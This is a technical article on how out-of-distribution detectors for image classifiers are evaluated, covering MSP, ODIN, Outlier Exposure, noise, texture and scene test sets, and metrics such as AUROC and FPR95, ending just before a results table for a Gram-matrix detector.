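# Noise, texture and scene datasets as tests of out-of-distribution detection

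## How a detector is tested with a borrowed dataset

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of finding inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model has learned to handle. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns a class even to a picture of something missing from its list, often with a high probability. An OOD detector is an additional rule that scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. What happens after a rejection depends on the setting. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling in a person, steering towards a safe state, and giving no prediction.

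*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives a medical example. A model trained to distinguish certain types of skin lesion may be shown a photograph of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, when it is used in a clinic. Neither picture fits any of the model's classes, so any diagnosis it returns will be wrong, even if it assigns that diagnosis a high probability. A working detector would refer both pictures to a dermatologist. Pictures of the lesion types in the training data are in-distribution (ID), and the other two are out-of-distribution (OOD).

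### The procedure

Nobody can gather a fair sample of everything such a model will ever meet. Researchers therefore use a substitute, namely pictures from some other dataset that already exists. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers nearly 40 detection methods, follow the usual steps:

1. Train a classifier on dataset A. This might be CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs show ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
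2. Take test images of A that the classifier has not seen, and add images from an unrelated dataset B that contains none of A's classes. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, is a common choice.
3. Run the detector on both groups and record one score per image.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the images of A from the images of B, then repeat with other datasets in the place of B.

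The procedure takes little work because nobody has to label the images of B. Every image from A counts as familiar and every image from B as unfamiliar. Many detectors have settings that need tuning, and tuning them on the test images spoils the test. Several early papers reported results on the same images used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside images for tuning, with OOD classes that do not appear in the test.

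*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares OOD detection with open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with almost the same goal. According to the survey, researchers in open-set recognition usually train on some classes of a dataset and test with the remaining classes, while researchers in OOD detection usually test with a different dataset. The difference matters a lot because two classes from one dataset tend to share a resolution and a style of photograph, and two datasets often don't.

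### The baseline detector and its first test sets

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) did much to establish this procedure in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They proposed a very simple detector and a set of standard tasks and metrics for judging it and later detectors.

The detector uses only what the classifier already computes. For each class k, the last layer of the network produces a raw number z_k, the logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

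p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the p_k, is the classifier's confidence in its answer. The detector rejects the image if the MSP is low.

Confidence of this kind is a poor guide when taken literally, because the exponential grows so fast. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of about 67%, while 6, 3 and 0 give about 95%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, its average confidence was 91%. They therefore claim only that MSP, though it may be high on OOD images, tends to be lower than on ID images, often by enough to tell the groups apart.

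Hendrycks and Gimpel borrowed photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, to test the two CIFAR datasets (CIFAR-100 is the version with 100 classes). For MNIST they borrowed handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, and black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. They added images of synthetic noise to both groups, drawing the values from a bell curve ("Gaussian") and, for MNIST only, also from a flat distribution ("uniform"). They give little argument for choosing these sets. They wanted realistic images and noise, and other people's datasets were one way to supply OOD examples at test time. The table gives their results in percent. AUROC measures separation, with 50 for a random detector and 100 for a perfect one, and the last column is the mean confidence on the borrowed images.

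| Training data | Borrowed images | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
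| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

The scores are high. Somewhat surprisingly, the CIFAR-100 network was more confident about pure noise than about photographs of scenes, so noise was the harder test for that network.

Near the end of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel advise later researchers to choose a variety of datasets and architectures of their own. They say evaluations need not use the exact ones in the paper's experiments.

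### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Accuracy is a bad measure for a detector, because if 99 images in 100 are familiar, a rule that never rejects anything is 99% accurate. Researchers have settled on other metrics, which a test with ten images can illustrate. Suppose MSP gives the five ID images confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the five OOD images 0.92, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a more anomalous score than a random ID image. With MSP, a lower confidence is more anomalous. There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The four OOD images with confidences of 0.50 and below score lower than every ID image, which makes 20 correctly ordered pairs. The OOD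 image at 0.92 scores lower than only the ID images at 0.99 and 0.95, which adds 2. The AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squeezing all ten confidences into the range between 0.90 and 0.91 without changing their order would leave it at 88% but make a sensible threshold much harder to find. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize the AUROC for this and show that a detector with a respectable AUROC can perform poorly in practice. One of their examples is ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before taking the maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-10 as A and SVHN as B, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9%, at the top of "good" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered in a footnote and themselves called debatable. Yet at a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 51% of the SVHN house numbers.

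AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. It depends on which group is treated as "positive", meaning the group that the detector is supposed to find. If OOD images are positive, precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects. In the ten-image example, averaging the precision at each newly found positive gives an AUPR of 92.5% with OOD as positive and 87.7% with ID as positive, whereas AUROC is the same either way. AUPR also depends on how common each group is. A random detector scores roughly the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR figure is hard to interpret without that share. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of CIFAR-10 against SUN, where a third of the images were ID, MSP had an AUPR of 89% with ID as positive (a random detector would get 33%) and 97% with OOD as positive (a random detector would get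 67%).

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of the negative group that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the positive group correctly. Its meaning depends on which group is treated as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector flags 95% of OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who built the NINCO test set, treat ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

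With only five images per group, "95%" has to mean all five. To accept every ID image, the detector must lower its threshold to 0.60, which also lets in one of the five OOD images, the one at 0.92, for an error rate of 20%. To catch every OOD image, it must reject everything up to 0.92, including the ID images at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, for an error rate of 60%. Both figures are an "FPR95" for the same detector on the same ten images.

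Papers often don't say which convention they use. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two without saying so, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some that never define the positive class. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images depends only on A, so an engineer can set it before deployment. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD images depends on B, which no one running a real system knows in advance. The false-alarm rate at that second threshold still indicates how many ID images would be wrongly rejected in order to catch nearly everything in B, but an engineer could not have chosen that threshold before deployment.

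### What B changes: content, appearance and distance

A semantic shift is a change in content from the training data, such as a picture of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no apple class. A covariate shift is a change in appearance that leaves the class the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier with a dog class should still recognise. Differences in camera, compression or drawing style also cause covariate shifts.

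In object recognition, OOD usually refers to semantic shift (the apple) and not to covariate shift (the blurry dog). Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that researchers agreed on how to treat semantic shift but not covariate shift. Researchers either left covariate-shifted images out of their tests or counted them as OOD, which conflicts with the aim of building classifiers that cope with new conditions. Another option, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) lists as failure detection, is to count the blurry dog as ID only if the classifier gets it right, so that a detector is not penalized for rejecting an image the classifier would have misread.

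Test sets are also classed as near-OOD or far-OOD by how closely they resemble the training data, A. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near because it also contains small photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples. They count SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes as far because these differ from CIFAR-10 both in meaning (a semantic shift) and in low-level image statistics (a covariate shift). Most far-OOD images thus carry both shifts, and the score alone doesn't show which one the detector responded to.

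The distinction between near and far is less clear for larger training sets. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 very diverse classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to judge by meaning which test sets are near to them and which are far, so they sorted the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The "far" sets in their ImageNet benchmark are therefore the ones that detectors already handled well, and high scores on them are to be expected. Researchers also draw the line in different places. OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of web photographs, is far-OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5* but near-OOD in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024). The latter also cites recent work that treats semantic shift as a matter of degree, which seems more accurate.

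The language experiments that Hendrycks and Gimpel ran alongside their image ones showed from the start that a detector's score depends on how far the borrowed data is from the training data. When they gave tweets to a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP separated the tweets from the newspaper text with an AUROC of 80%. For weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the AUROC was 61%, not far above chance. They also trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it with 5 subjects held back from the same collection. The AUROC was 75%, lower than for any of the borrowed image sets in the table.

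### The assumption behind the score

The procedure measures whether a detector's scores separate A from B, but researchers want to know whether the detector would flag unfamiliar things in general, like the skin condition that was missing from the training data. Inferring the second from the first assumes that the scores differ because B shows unfamiliar things, and not because its pictures are sharper, smoother or otherwise unlike those of A. One reason to doubt this is that detectors do react to appearance. *ImageNet-OOD* found that all the detectors it studied responded to covariate shift, including corrupted pictures of familiar classes.

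In the founding paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector for MNIST by training an extra network module to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. The training included no letters, yet the detector's AUROC rounded to 100% on all five borrowed sets, including the letters of notMNIST, where MSP on the same kind of network reached 87%. The module may have learned something general about what a normal digit looks like, or it may have learned to spot small differences in how images are made. Either could explain these scores, so the tests don't show which one it learned.

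## The test suite of noise, textures and scenes, and its first results

Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to pick their own test sets. Two papers that did so supplied many of the noise, texture and scene sets that others later used. The first introduced the detector ODIN at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018, and the second introduced the training method Outlier Exposure at the same conference in 2019. Their scores were measured on classifiers of that time.

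### ODIN and its seven test sets

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, wanted to improve on MSP without retraining the classifier. Their detector, ODIN, divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

MSP corresponds to T = 1, whereas ODIN usually ran at T = 1000. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 give a top probability of about 95% at T = 1 but only 33.4% at T = 1000, barely more than an even three-way split. These probabilities can still be useful because a detector only needs to rank images correctly. At such a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the average of the others, and Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for ID images.

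ODIN also changes each pixel value by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the top probability, and scores the altered image instead of the original. This tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups.

The main tests used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, so photographs from other datasets had to match that size. Liang and colleagues took 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of the ImageNet object photographs, and 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of scene from LSUN. They made two versions of each set, one by cropping a random patch from every image and one by shrinking the whole image. Either method can leave traces unrelated to the content. They also added iSUN, a set of 8,925 scenes from SUN, which they shrank, and 10,000 images each of Gaussian and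 uniform noise.

In the headline result, ODIN cut the FPR95 of a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, from 34.7% to 4.3%. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, and the FPR95 here is the share of Tiny ImageNet patches wrongly accepted as ID. The table gives the same error rate, in percent, for the DenseNets on all seven sets and on the other CIFAR set, whose results the paper puts in an appendix.

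| Borrowed images | CIFAR-10: MSP | CIFAR-10: ODIN | CIFAR-100: MSP | CIFAR-100: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, patches | 34.7 | 4.3 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 | 7.5 | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| LSUN, patches | 39.3 | 8.7 | 69.4 | 17.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 | 3.8 | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| iSUN, shrunk | 37.2 | 6.3 | 84.8 | 49.5 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
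| The other CIFAR set | 57.1 | 47.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MSP accepted nearly all of the noise and ODIN rejected nearly all of it, but the two methods had nearly the same error rate on CIFAR-10 pictures. The contrast was even sharper when Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing. ODIN reduced the DenseNet's error rate on uniform noise from 100% to 0.9%, but on the 20 unseen classes only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They expected similar images to be harder to separate, and by a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of images, the 20 classes were closer to the training data than any of the photographs borrowed from other datasets.

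The size of the headline gain also depends on the network. On a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, the error rate on the same pair of datasets fell from 38.9% to 23.4%, a respectable but much smaller improvement.

For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and chose the T and ε that gave the lowest error rate on them, so ODIN was tuned on images from every set it was tested on. The *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* leave ODIN out of their comparison because this practice has been criticized. The objection is fair in principle, but the tuning explains little of the headline gain. When Liang and colleagues tuned on either kind of noise and then tested on the Tiny ImageNet patches, the DenseNet's error rate was still 4.3%. The worst choice of tuning set, the LSUN patches, raised it to 6.6%. The Wide ResNet's error rate ranged from 23.4% to 27.1%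 depending on the tuning set.

### How Outlier Exposure works

Hendrycks and colleagues took a different route and trained the classifier itself to be unsure about outliers. They started with a finished classifier and fine-tuned it, usually for ten more passes through the training data, on ID images together with an auxiliary set of unrelated images. The fine-tuning minimises this sum:

mean over ID images of [−log p_y] + λ × mean over auxiliary images of [−(1/k) Σ_j log p_j]

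Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, k is the number of classes, and λ, which sets the weight of the auxiliary images, is 0.5 in the image experiments. The ID part is the usual training loss. The auxiliary part is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the loss on an auxiliary image, before weighting by λ, is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%. Fine-tuning therefore pushes MSP down on the auxiliary images, with the aim of also lowering it on outliers of other kinds. It raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

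Hendrycks and colleagues took the auxiliary images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures from the web. That resolution was too low for classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels, and unrelated to 80 Million Tiny Images) or on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For those two, they used ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 classes.

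They kept the test outliers out of training because real outliers are unknown in advance. They removed the CIFAR images from the Tiny Images collection and the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, and they used one setting for all test sets. They chose λ with a separate group of validation outliers, which included uniform noise and in-distribution pictures damaged by, for example, inverting their colours or shuffling their pieces. Uniform noise closely resembles the noise in the test, so the test noise was perhaps a little less unfamiliar than the other outliers, though a single number like λ can't carry much information about it.

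"Unseen" also describes particular images more than kinds of image, because a collection as broad as 80 Million Tiny Images could well include kitchens and churches like those in the scene datasets. The paper's code repository, *Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), offers a stricter alternative, a subset of 300,000 images that excludes anything belonging to a CIFAR, Places or LSUN class.

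### The results set by set

The suite for the CIFAR classifiers has eight test sets, about twice as many as most papers used at the time. Three are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every value is −1 or 1 with equal probability) and Blobs (computer-generated shapes with definite edges). The others are Textures (the Describable Textures photographs), the SVHN house numbers, Places365, LSUN and whichever CIFAR set the classifier wasn't trained on. The suite for the Tiny ImageNet classifier replaces the CIFAR set with ImageNet pictures from 800 other classes. The suite for the Places365 classifier replaces the scene sets with ImageNet-1K, Icons-50 (icons and emojis) and Places69 (photographs from 69 scene categories missing from Places365).

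The table gives FPR95 in percent for MSP before and after Outlier Exposure. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly rejected, so these figures are not comparable with ODIN's. The last row leaves out Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise and Blobs.

| Borrowed images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 12.1 | 72.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 9.4 |
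| Rademacher noise | 47.6 → 0.5 | 39.0 → 17.1 | 51.7 → 49.0 | 60.4 → 13.5 |
| Blobs | 16.2 → 0.6 | 58.0 → 12.1 | 79.4 → 0.0 | 73.7 → 0.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 → 12.2 | 71.5 → 54.4 | 76.4 → 4.8 | 84.1 → 49.9 |
| SVHN | 28.8 → 4.8 | 69.3 → 42.9 | 52.3 → 0.4 | 19.9 → 0.0 |
| Places365 | 47.5 → 17.3 | 70.4 → 49.8 | 63.6 → 0.4 | – |
| LSUN | 38.7 → 12.1 | 74.0 → 57.5 | 67.0 → 0.4 | – |
| The other CIFAR set | 43.5 → 28.0 | 64.9 → 62.1 | – | – |
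| ImageNet | – | – | 67.3 → 11.6 | 86.3 → 65.3 |
| Icons-50 | – | – | – | 59.1 → 0.0 |
| Places69 | – | – | – | 87.3 → 87.5 |
| **Mean of all eight** | 34.9 → 9.5 | 62.7 → 38.5 | 66.3 → 14.0 | 63.5 → 28.2 |
| **Mean without synthetic sets** | 40.3 → 14.9 | 70.0 → 53.3 | 65.3 → 3.5 | 67.3 → 40.5 |

Outlier Exposure improved detection in almost every test, often by a lot. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on SVHN, but MSP already had a mean FPR95 of only 6.3% there, which left little room for improvement. Outlier Exposure lowered it to 0.1%.

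The synthetic images make the final average look better on both CIFAR datasets. Without them, the mean false-positive rate after Outlier Exposure rises from 9.5% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 detector that catches 95% of the outliers in the five remaining sets would therefore reject about half of the images it should accept. Outlier Exposure improves the CIFAR-10 mean by about 25 percentage points with or without the synthetic sets, but excluding them shrinks the CIFAR-100 improvement from 24 points to 17.

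### Why noise was hardest for Tiny ImageNet

With Tiny ImageNet as the training data, leaving out the synthetic sets lowers the mean after Outlier Exposure from 14.0% to 3.5%. The synthetic errors came from Gaussian noise (45.4%) and Rademacher noise (49.0%), compared with 11.6% for unfamiliar ImageNet classes. The detector caught 95% of the blobs with almost no false alarms. Before fine-tuning, the synthetic sets hardly affected the mean (66.3% with them, 65.3% without). Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the errors on photographs but left most of those on noise.

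The auxiliary images clearly explain part of this. The classifier was trained on photographs from thousands of other ImageNet classes, which have much in common with pictures of objects, scenes and surfaces but almost nothing with random pixels. One of the test sets came from the same collection. Hendrycks and colleagues report a related trade-off. When they gave extra weight to the auxiliary images that were difficult for a network, detection improved on the hardest outliers but became slightly worse on noise.

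But resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Outlier Exposure also used natural images for the CIFAR classifiers, and their errors on both kinds of noise fell sharply, to below 1% for CIFAR-10. The Tiny ImageNet classifier started from a much lower AUROC on Gaussian noise, 33.7% before Outlier Exposure compared with 94.7% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC was well below chance, so it was usually more confident about noise than about in-distribution images.

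The results also depend on the detection score. MSP uses only the highest probability, although the fine-tuning acts on all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tried the auxiliary part of the training loss, −(1/k) Σ_j log p_j, as a score. It is high when the classifier gives many classes a probability close to zero, as it tends to do for familiar images, and low when the probabilities are nearly equal. With the same fine-tuned Tiny ImageNet classifier, this score raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1% and lowered the mean FPR95 over all eight sets from 14.0% to 7.5%. Much of the apparent failure to detect noise therefore came from MSP, because the classifier's outputs already contained the information needed to reject most of the noise.

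Hendrycks and colleagues tried adding noise-distorted images to the auxiliary set as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Increasing the variety of outliers helped more. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes had a mean AUPR of 78.5%, compared with 85.1% for one trained with 30, and further classes added little. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the 80 million Tiny Images worked almost as well as a larger sample.

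### Blobs compared with unseen scenes and objects

The sharpest contrast in the suite is between the Places365 classifier's results on Blobs and Places69. With Outlier Exposure, its AUROC on Blobs rose from 41.9%, worse than chance, to 100% after rounding. On Places69, its AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and its FPR95 stayed at about 87%. Its AUPR there rose from 23.4% to 24.9%, where a random detector would get about 17% because one test image in six was OOD. The two test sets count equally towards the mean FPR95, which fell from 63.5% to 28.2%. That mean is a poor guide to how well a scene classifier detects new kinds of scene, because Outlier Exposure barely helped on Places69, the only test set that poses this problem.

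The result was similar with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the borrowed set. The two datasets share no classes, though some of their classes are related (CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class and CIFAR-10 has a truck class). Fine-tuning with the practice images raised the AUROC from 75.3% to 97.2% on Blobs, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10.

Outlier Exposure did sometimes help with new classes. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 87.9% to 93.3%. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, it raised the AUROC on 800 unfamiliar ImageNet classes from 72.8% to 97.9%. That larger gain is probably due in part to the auxiliary images, which also came from ImageNet. The Places365 classifier, by contrast, had to recognise new scenes after training with auxiliary images from a collection best known for objects. But a shared source is evidently not enough,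 since the CIFAR images came from the Tiny Images collection, and training with the rest of that collection barely improved the CIFAR-100 classifier's results on CIFAR-10.

Image size may also limit Outlier Exposure. According to the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, the method's developers got it to work on Tiny ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels but not on ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224.

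### Reuse in later papers

DeVries and Taylor (2018) reused ODIN's datasets almost immediately in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. They could download most of them from ODIN's project page. They also pooled all the photographs into one set, so that a single threshold had to work for every source. They considered this the closest match to real use, where a detector can't have a separate threshold for each kind of out-of-distribution input.

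By 2021 the two suites had partly merged. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) used all eight of the Outlier Exposure sets for CIFAR-10, with LSUN in ODIN's two versions, and added iSUN. Their auxiliary data was the cleaned set of 300,000 images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with 40% of its labels wrong, they reported a mean FPR95 (here the share of OOD images accepted) of 92.0% for MSP, 24.9% with Outlier Exposure and 13.4% with their own method. Three of the ten sets in that mean are synthetic, so it may be distorted in the same way as the earlier means.

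In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) dropped the synthetic images but kept Textures, SVHN, LSUN, Places365, Tiny ImageNet and the other CIFAR set. They trained on versions of the CIFAR datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With CIFAR-100, their detector wrongly accepted 17.6% of the SVHN house numbers and 58.5% of the textures, but 86.0% of the images from the other CIFAR set and 88.2% of those from Tiny ImageNet. The training task was harder than in 2019, so these figures don't measure progress since then, but as in 2019, house numbers were easier to detect than small photographs of objects.

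Miao and colleagues also used 80 Million Tiny Images as their outlier data, which by then made the work harder to repeat. The collection is no longer on its official website and survives only as copies elsewhere on the internet, according to a note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, part of the pytorch-ood software library for OOD detection.

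## Noise images and blobs as basic checks

Anyone can generate noise images with a few lines of code, whereas a photograph collection can become unavailable online, as 80 Million Tiny Images partly has. Synthetic images also contain no objects, so they are indisputably OOD for an object classifier, and a good detector should reject them easily. Some detectors reject all of them, but others that do well on photographs always accept a plain black image.

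### How the images are made

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at every pixel. To make a noise image, a program draws each number independently at random. The numbers come from a bell curve in Gaussian noise, a fixed range (0 to 1 or −1 to 1) in uniform noise, and just the two values −1 and 1 in Rademacher noise. Bernoulli noise uses only 0 and 1. Hendrycks and colleagues used it in place of Rademacher noise for their SVHN classifier, whose inputs run from 0 to 1.

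Blobs differ from noise images because their pixels are not independent. One way to make them is to blur noise until neighbouring values are similar, which creates amorphous shapes, and then set every value below a threshold to zero, which gives the shapes edges.

Noise datasets with the same name can contain quite different images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) draws its Gaussian noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clips it to the range from 0 to 1. About 31% of that distribution lies below 0 and another 31% above 1, so some 62% of the values end up at exactly 0 or 1, which makes the result closer to Bernoulli noise than its name suggests. Software can add to the confusion, as in the detectors library, where the class for Rademacher noise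 has the description for Blobs in its source code.

Detection performance can depend heavily on the type of noise. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, separated Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly but did worse than chance on Rademacher noise, with an AUROC of 44.2%.

### What sets noise apart from a photograph

Noise images can have the same overall brightness and contrast as the training data. Many classifiers receive inputs standardised so that each colour channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training set. Rademacher noise has exactly the same mean and standard deviation. It contains at most eight colours, because each of its three channels has two possible values, but it differs from the training images most clearly in how its pixels are arranged.

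Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface, so their values tend to be close. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 for unrelated values and 1 for values that rise and fall together perfectly. If neighbouring values have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, the average squared difference between them is:

2σ²(1 − ρ)

For independent noise, ρ is 0 and the result is 2σ². For a photograph with a correlation of, say, 0.95, it is 0.1σ², one twentieth as large, which is why noise looks grainy by comparison.

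That difference is enough to build a detector. One channel of a 32 × 32 image has 32 × 31 = 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours. For noise, the correlation computed from that many pairs typically differs from zero by only about 1/√992, or 0.03. A rule that rejects every image with a correlation below 0.3 would therefore catch practically all Gaussian, uniform, Rademacher and Bernoulli noise, and it should reject few ordinary photographs. The rule needs no classifier, but it would accept a photograph of an apple as readily as one of a truck, so it would be useless for finding unseen classes.

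The rule would probably fail to detect blobs. If a program replaces every noise value with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, neighbouring squares share six of their nine values, and the correlation rises from 0 to 6/9, or about 0.67. Applying the threshold changes that figure somewhat but leaves large patches of equal value. The rule also fails on a completely black image, because the correlation is undefined when the values don't vary.

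### Detectors that reject noise almost perfectly

The early layers of a convolutional network respond to small local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into features that help tell the classes apart. A detector that uses the early layers' outputs therefore has much the same information as the correlation rule.

Abdelzad and colleagues built an out-of-distribution detector that uses the output of a single layer. They average the absolute values within each channel, so a layer with 64 channels gives 64 numbers per image. They then train a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single group of examples, on these numbers for the training images. The detector rejects any image too far outside the boundary. To choose the layer, they compared detection errors on one other dataset, which was Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers.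 The best layer was always an early one, such as the second convolutional layer for a CIFAR-10 classifier with the VGG16 architecture.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for two networks trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector takes the features just before the logits and measures their distance from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies.

| Network and borrowed images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Early layer |
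|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Gaussian noise | 12.5 | 48.8 | 82.6 | 100 |
| VGG16, uniform noise | 8.1 | 42.2 | 65.7 | 100 |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 74.0 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 95.4 |
| ResNet, Gaussian noise | 51.2 | 18.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet, uniform noise | 72.6 | 53.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 75.1 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 97.7 |

The early-layer detector separates the noise perfectly on both networks, but the other detectors vary widely. An AUROC of 8.1% means that VGG16 was more confident about a random noise image than about a random CIFAR-100 photograph 92% of the time. ODIN did worse than MSP on the ResNet's noise, although Liang and colleagues had reduced ODIN's error rate on Gaussian noise to 0.2% with a DenseNet trained on the same photographs.

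Like ODIN, the early-layer detector in the table slightly alters the input first, and Abdelzad and colleagues set the size of the alteration using 20% of the images from the OOD sets. This advantage can't explain the perfect scores on CIFAR-10, because the detector's AUROC on noise there was still 100% without the alteration. A bigger limitation is that they never tested a CIFAR classifier on the other CIFAR set, which also contains small photographs of objects.

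Sastry and Oore (2019) did run that test, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. Their detector looks at which features occur together. For one layer of the network, let F be a table with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix is:

G = F Fᵀ

The Gram matrix's entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of the two channels' values. The entry is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places, wherever those are in the image. Gram matrices capture texture and pattern, which is why researchers also use them to copy the style of one picture onto another. Sastry and Oore compute ten versions of the matrix. For version p, they raise every value in F to the power p, form the matrix, and take the p-th root of each entry, which gives strong responses more weight.

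Next, the detector records the lowest and highest value of every entry among the training images that the classifier assigns to each class. If the classifier labels a new image a dog, the detector compares the image's entries with the dog ranges. An entry inside its range has a deviation of zero. For a range from 2 to 10, a value of 15 has a deviation of (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5, and a value of 1 has a deviation of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The detector adds up the deviations within each layer, divides each layer's total by that layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, and adds the results. It needs no OOD images for tuning.

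The table shows the percentage of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. A random detector would reject 5%. The figures are averages over a ResNet and a DenseNet.

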